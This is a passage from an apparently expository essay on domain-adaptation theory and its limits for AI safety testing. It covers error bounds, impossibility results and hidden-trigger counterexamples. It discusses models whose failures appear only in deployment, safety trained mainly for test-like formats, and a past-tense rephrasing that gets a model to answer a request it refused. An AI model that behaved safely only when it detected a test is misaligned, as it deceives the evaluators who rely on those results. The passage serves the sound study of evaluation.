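The mathematics behind these results is older than language models. Researchers in domain adaptation study classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and used on someone else's. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on the error of such a classifier. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

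deployment error ≤ test error + d/2 + λ

The last two terms depend on a chosen class of rules, such as all rules that add up scores for individual words. The term d/2 is the largest difference, for any pair of rules in the class, between how often the two disagree in testing and how often they disagree in deployment. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, in testing plus deployment, that any rule in the class can achieve. With a test error of 2%, a d/2 of 5 points and a λ of 1 point, the deployment error is at most 8%.

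The joint rule is the rule with the lowest total error across testing and deployment. In deployment, the classifier is wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d/2 higher in deployment than in testing, and in testing they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and d/2 gives the bound.

Analysts can estimate d, or at least a lower limit for it, with a classifier that separates unlabelled test inputs from deployment inputs. Estimating λ is harder because it includes a rule's error in deployment, and measuring that error requires deployment inputs with correct labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of these labelled inputs would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. Likewise, an evaluator with enough graded answers from deployment could count the failures directly.

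They illustrated the theory with Amazon reviews, training classifiers on reviews of one type of product to tell positive from negative reviews of another. They treated λ as negligible because a rule that scores positive and negative words should work for any product. When they trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on clothing, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, too large for the bound to be useful. However, classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors, as the theory suggests.

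The bound also applies to the counterexample with the hidden trigger. A classifier that predicts "no failure" for every prompt has an error equal to the model's failure rate. If the class includes a rule that detects the trigger, that rule is always right and λ is zero, but d/2 is at least 10 points because the trigger is 10 points more common in deployment. If the class contains only rules that give every prompt the same answer, d is zero but λ is about 10 points. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could include every possible rule, but d/2 would then be the total variation distance, which can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions.

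### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can avoid the distance term or λ in general without labelled deployment data. A small distance and a small λ are enough together, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not, however much data the learner has.

One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and deployment contains only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The distance between the two sets is tiny when measured using rules that split the line at a single threshold. The covariate shift assumption holds because no point occurs in both sets. A learner that has seen only zeros will predict 0 everywhere and always be wrong in deployment. A harmful request that a model refuses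 and a past-tense version that it answers resemble neighbouring points on this line.

The proof again uses two cases that look identical in the training data. The even-numbered points are all labelled 0 in one case and all labelled 1 in the other. Any prediction that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%. Every learning method therefore has a case where its error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

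Ben-David and colleagues also construct two tasks with the same training data and the same unlabelled deployment inputs. Reweighting the training data to match deployment turns an always-wrong classifier into a nearly perfect one in the first task and does the reverse in the second. The covariate shift assumption holds only in the first task, but the learner cannot tell which task it faces without deployment labels. An evaluator who reweights a safety test to match deployment likewise risks making its results less accurate.

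The problem remains even when an evaluator only wants to measure a fixed model, as is usually the case, rather than train a new one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that knowing the exact distributions of labeled test data and deployment inputs isn't enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment. The analyst also needs assumptions that fix how likely each label is for each input.

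One response, from Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, is to use algorithms that compare training inputs with deployment inputs and either reject the shift or return a classifier with a guarantee. These algorithms assume nothing about the deployment inputs. They run reasonably fast for some simple kinds of rule, but for others any such algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with the number of input variables. When no rule fits both the training and deployment data perfectly, the guarantee still includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid it.

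### Worst cases and ordinary models

These proofs can be read as an argument for other kinds of evidence. Srivastava recommends combining tests with limits on the model's architecture, safeguards in training, inspection of internals and monitoring after release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar argument about severe harms. Safety-critical industries typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and the review says no known method can show this with black-box testing alone. By the formula for null results, doing so would take about 3 billion independent tests without a failure. However, the proofs don't show that the alternatives are good enough, and each needs its own evidence.

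The other reading is that real models are smoother than the worst case. Srivastava writes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. Garg and colleagues provide evidence for this view with a simple method that estimates deployment error from a classifier's confidence. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of test inputs, they find the confidence level that 10% of test inputs fall below. If 25% of deployment inputs fall below the same level, they estimate a deployment error of 25%. Across many image and text datasets, with shifts such as blurred pictures and new subgroups, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

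Confidence is a less promising guide to safety, because a model can be just as confident in a harmful answer as in a refusal. Safety also appears to depend on context in models without a deliberately planted trigger. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety changed with the answer format and the scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. It suggests that developers may have trained models to be safe mainly in the format that tests use, but the researchers could not examine the training data to check.

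Smoothness is therefore a more reasonable assumption for some differences than for others. A model that safely answers questions about cooking will probably do the same for gardening, and developers have little reason to train it otherwise. The assumption is weakest for features that distinguish tests from real use, because training can reward good behaviour specifically in test-like conditions. Those features are also the most likely to be rare in testing and common in deployment.

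After release, an evaluator can avoid the problem by grading a random sample of real conversations, which gives a valid error band whatever triggers the model has. The estimate holds only for harms the grader can recognise, and only while use stays the same. Sampling also comes too late for a harm that must not happen even once.
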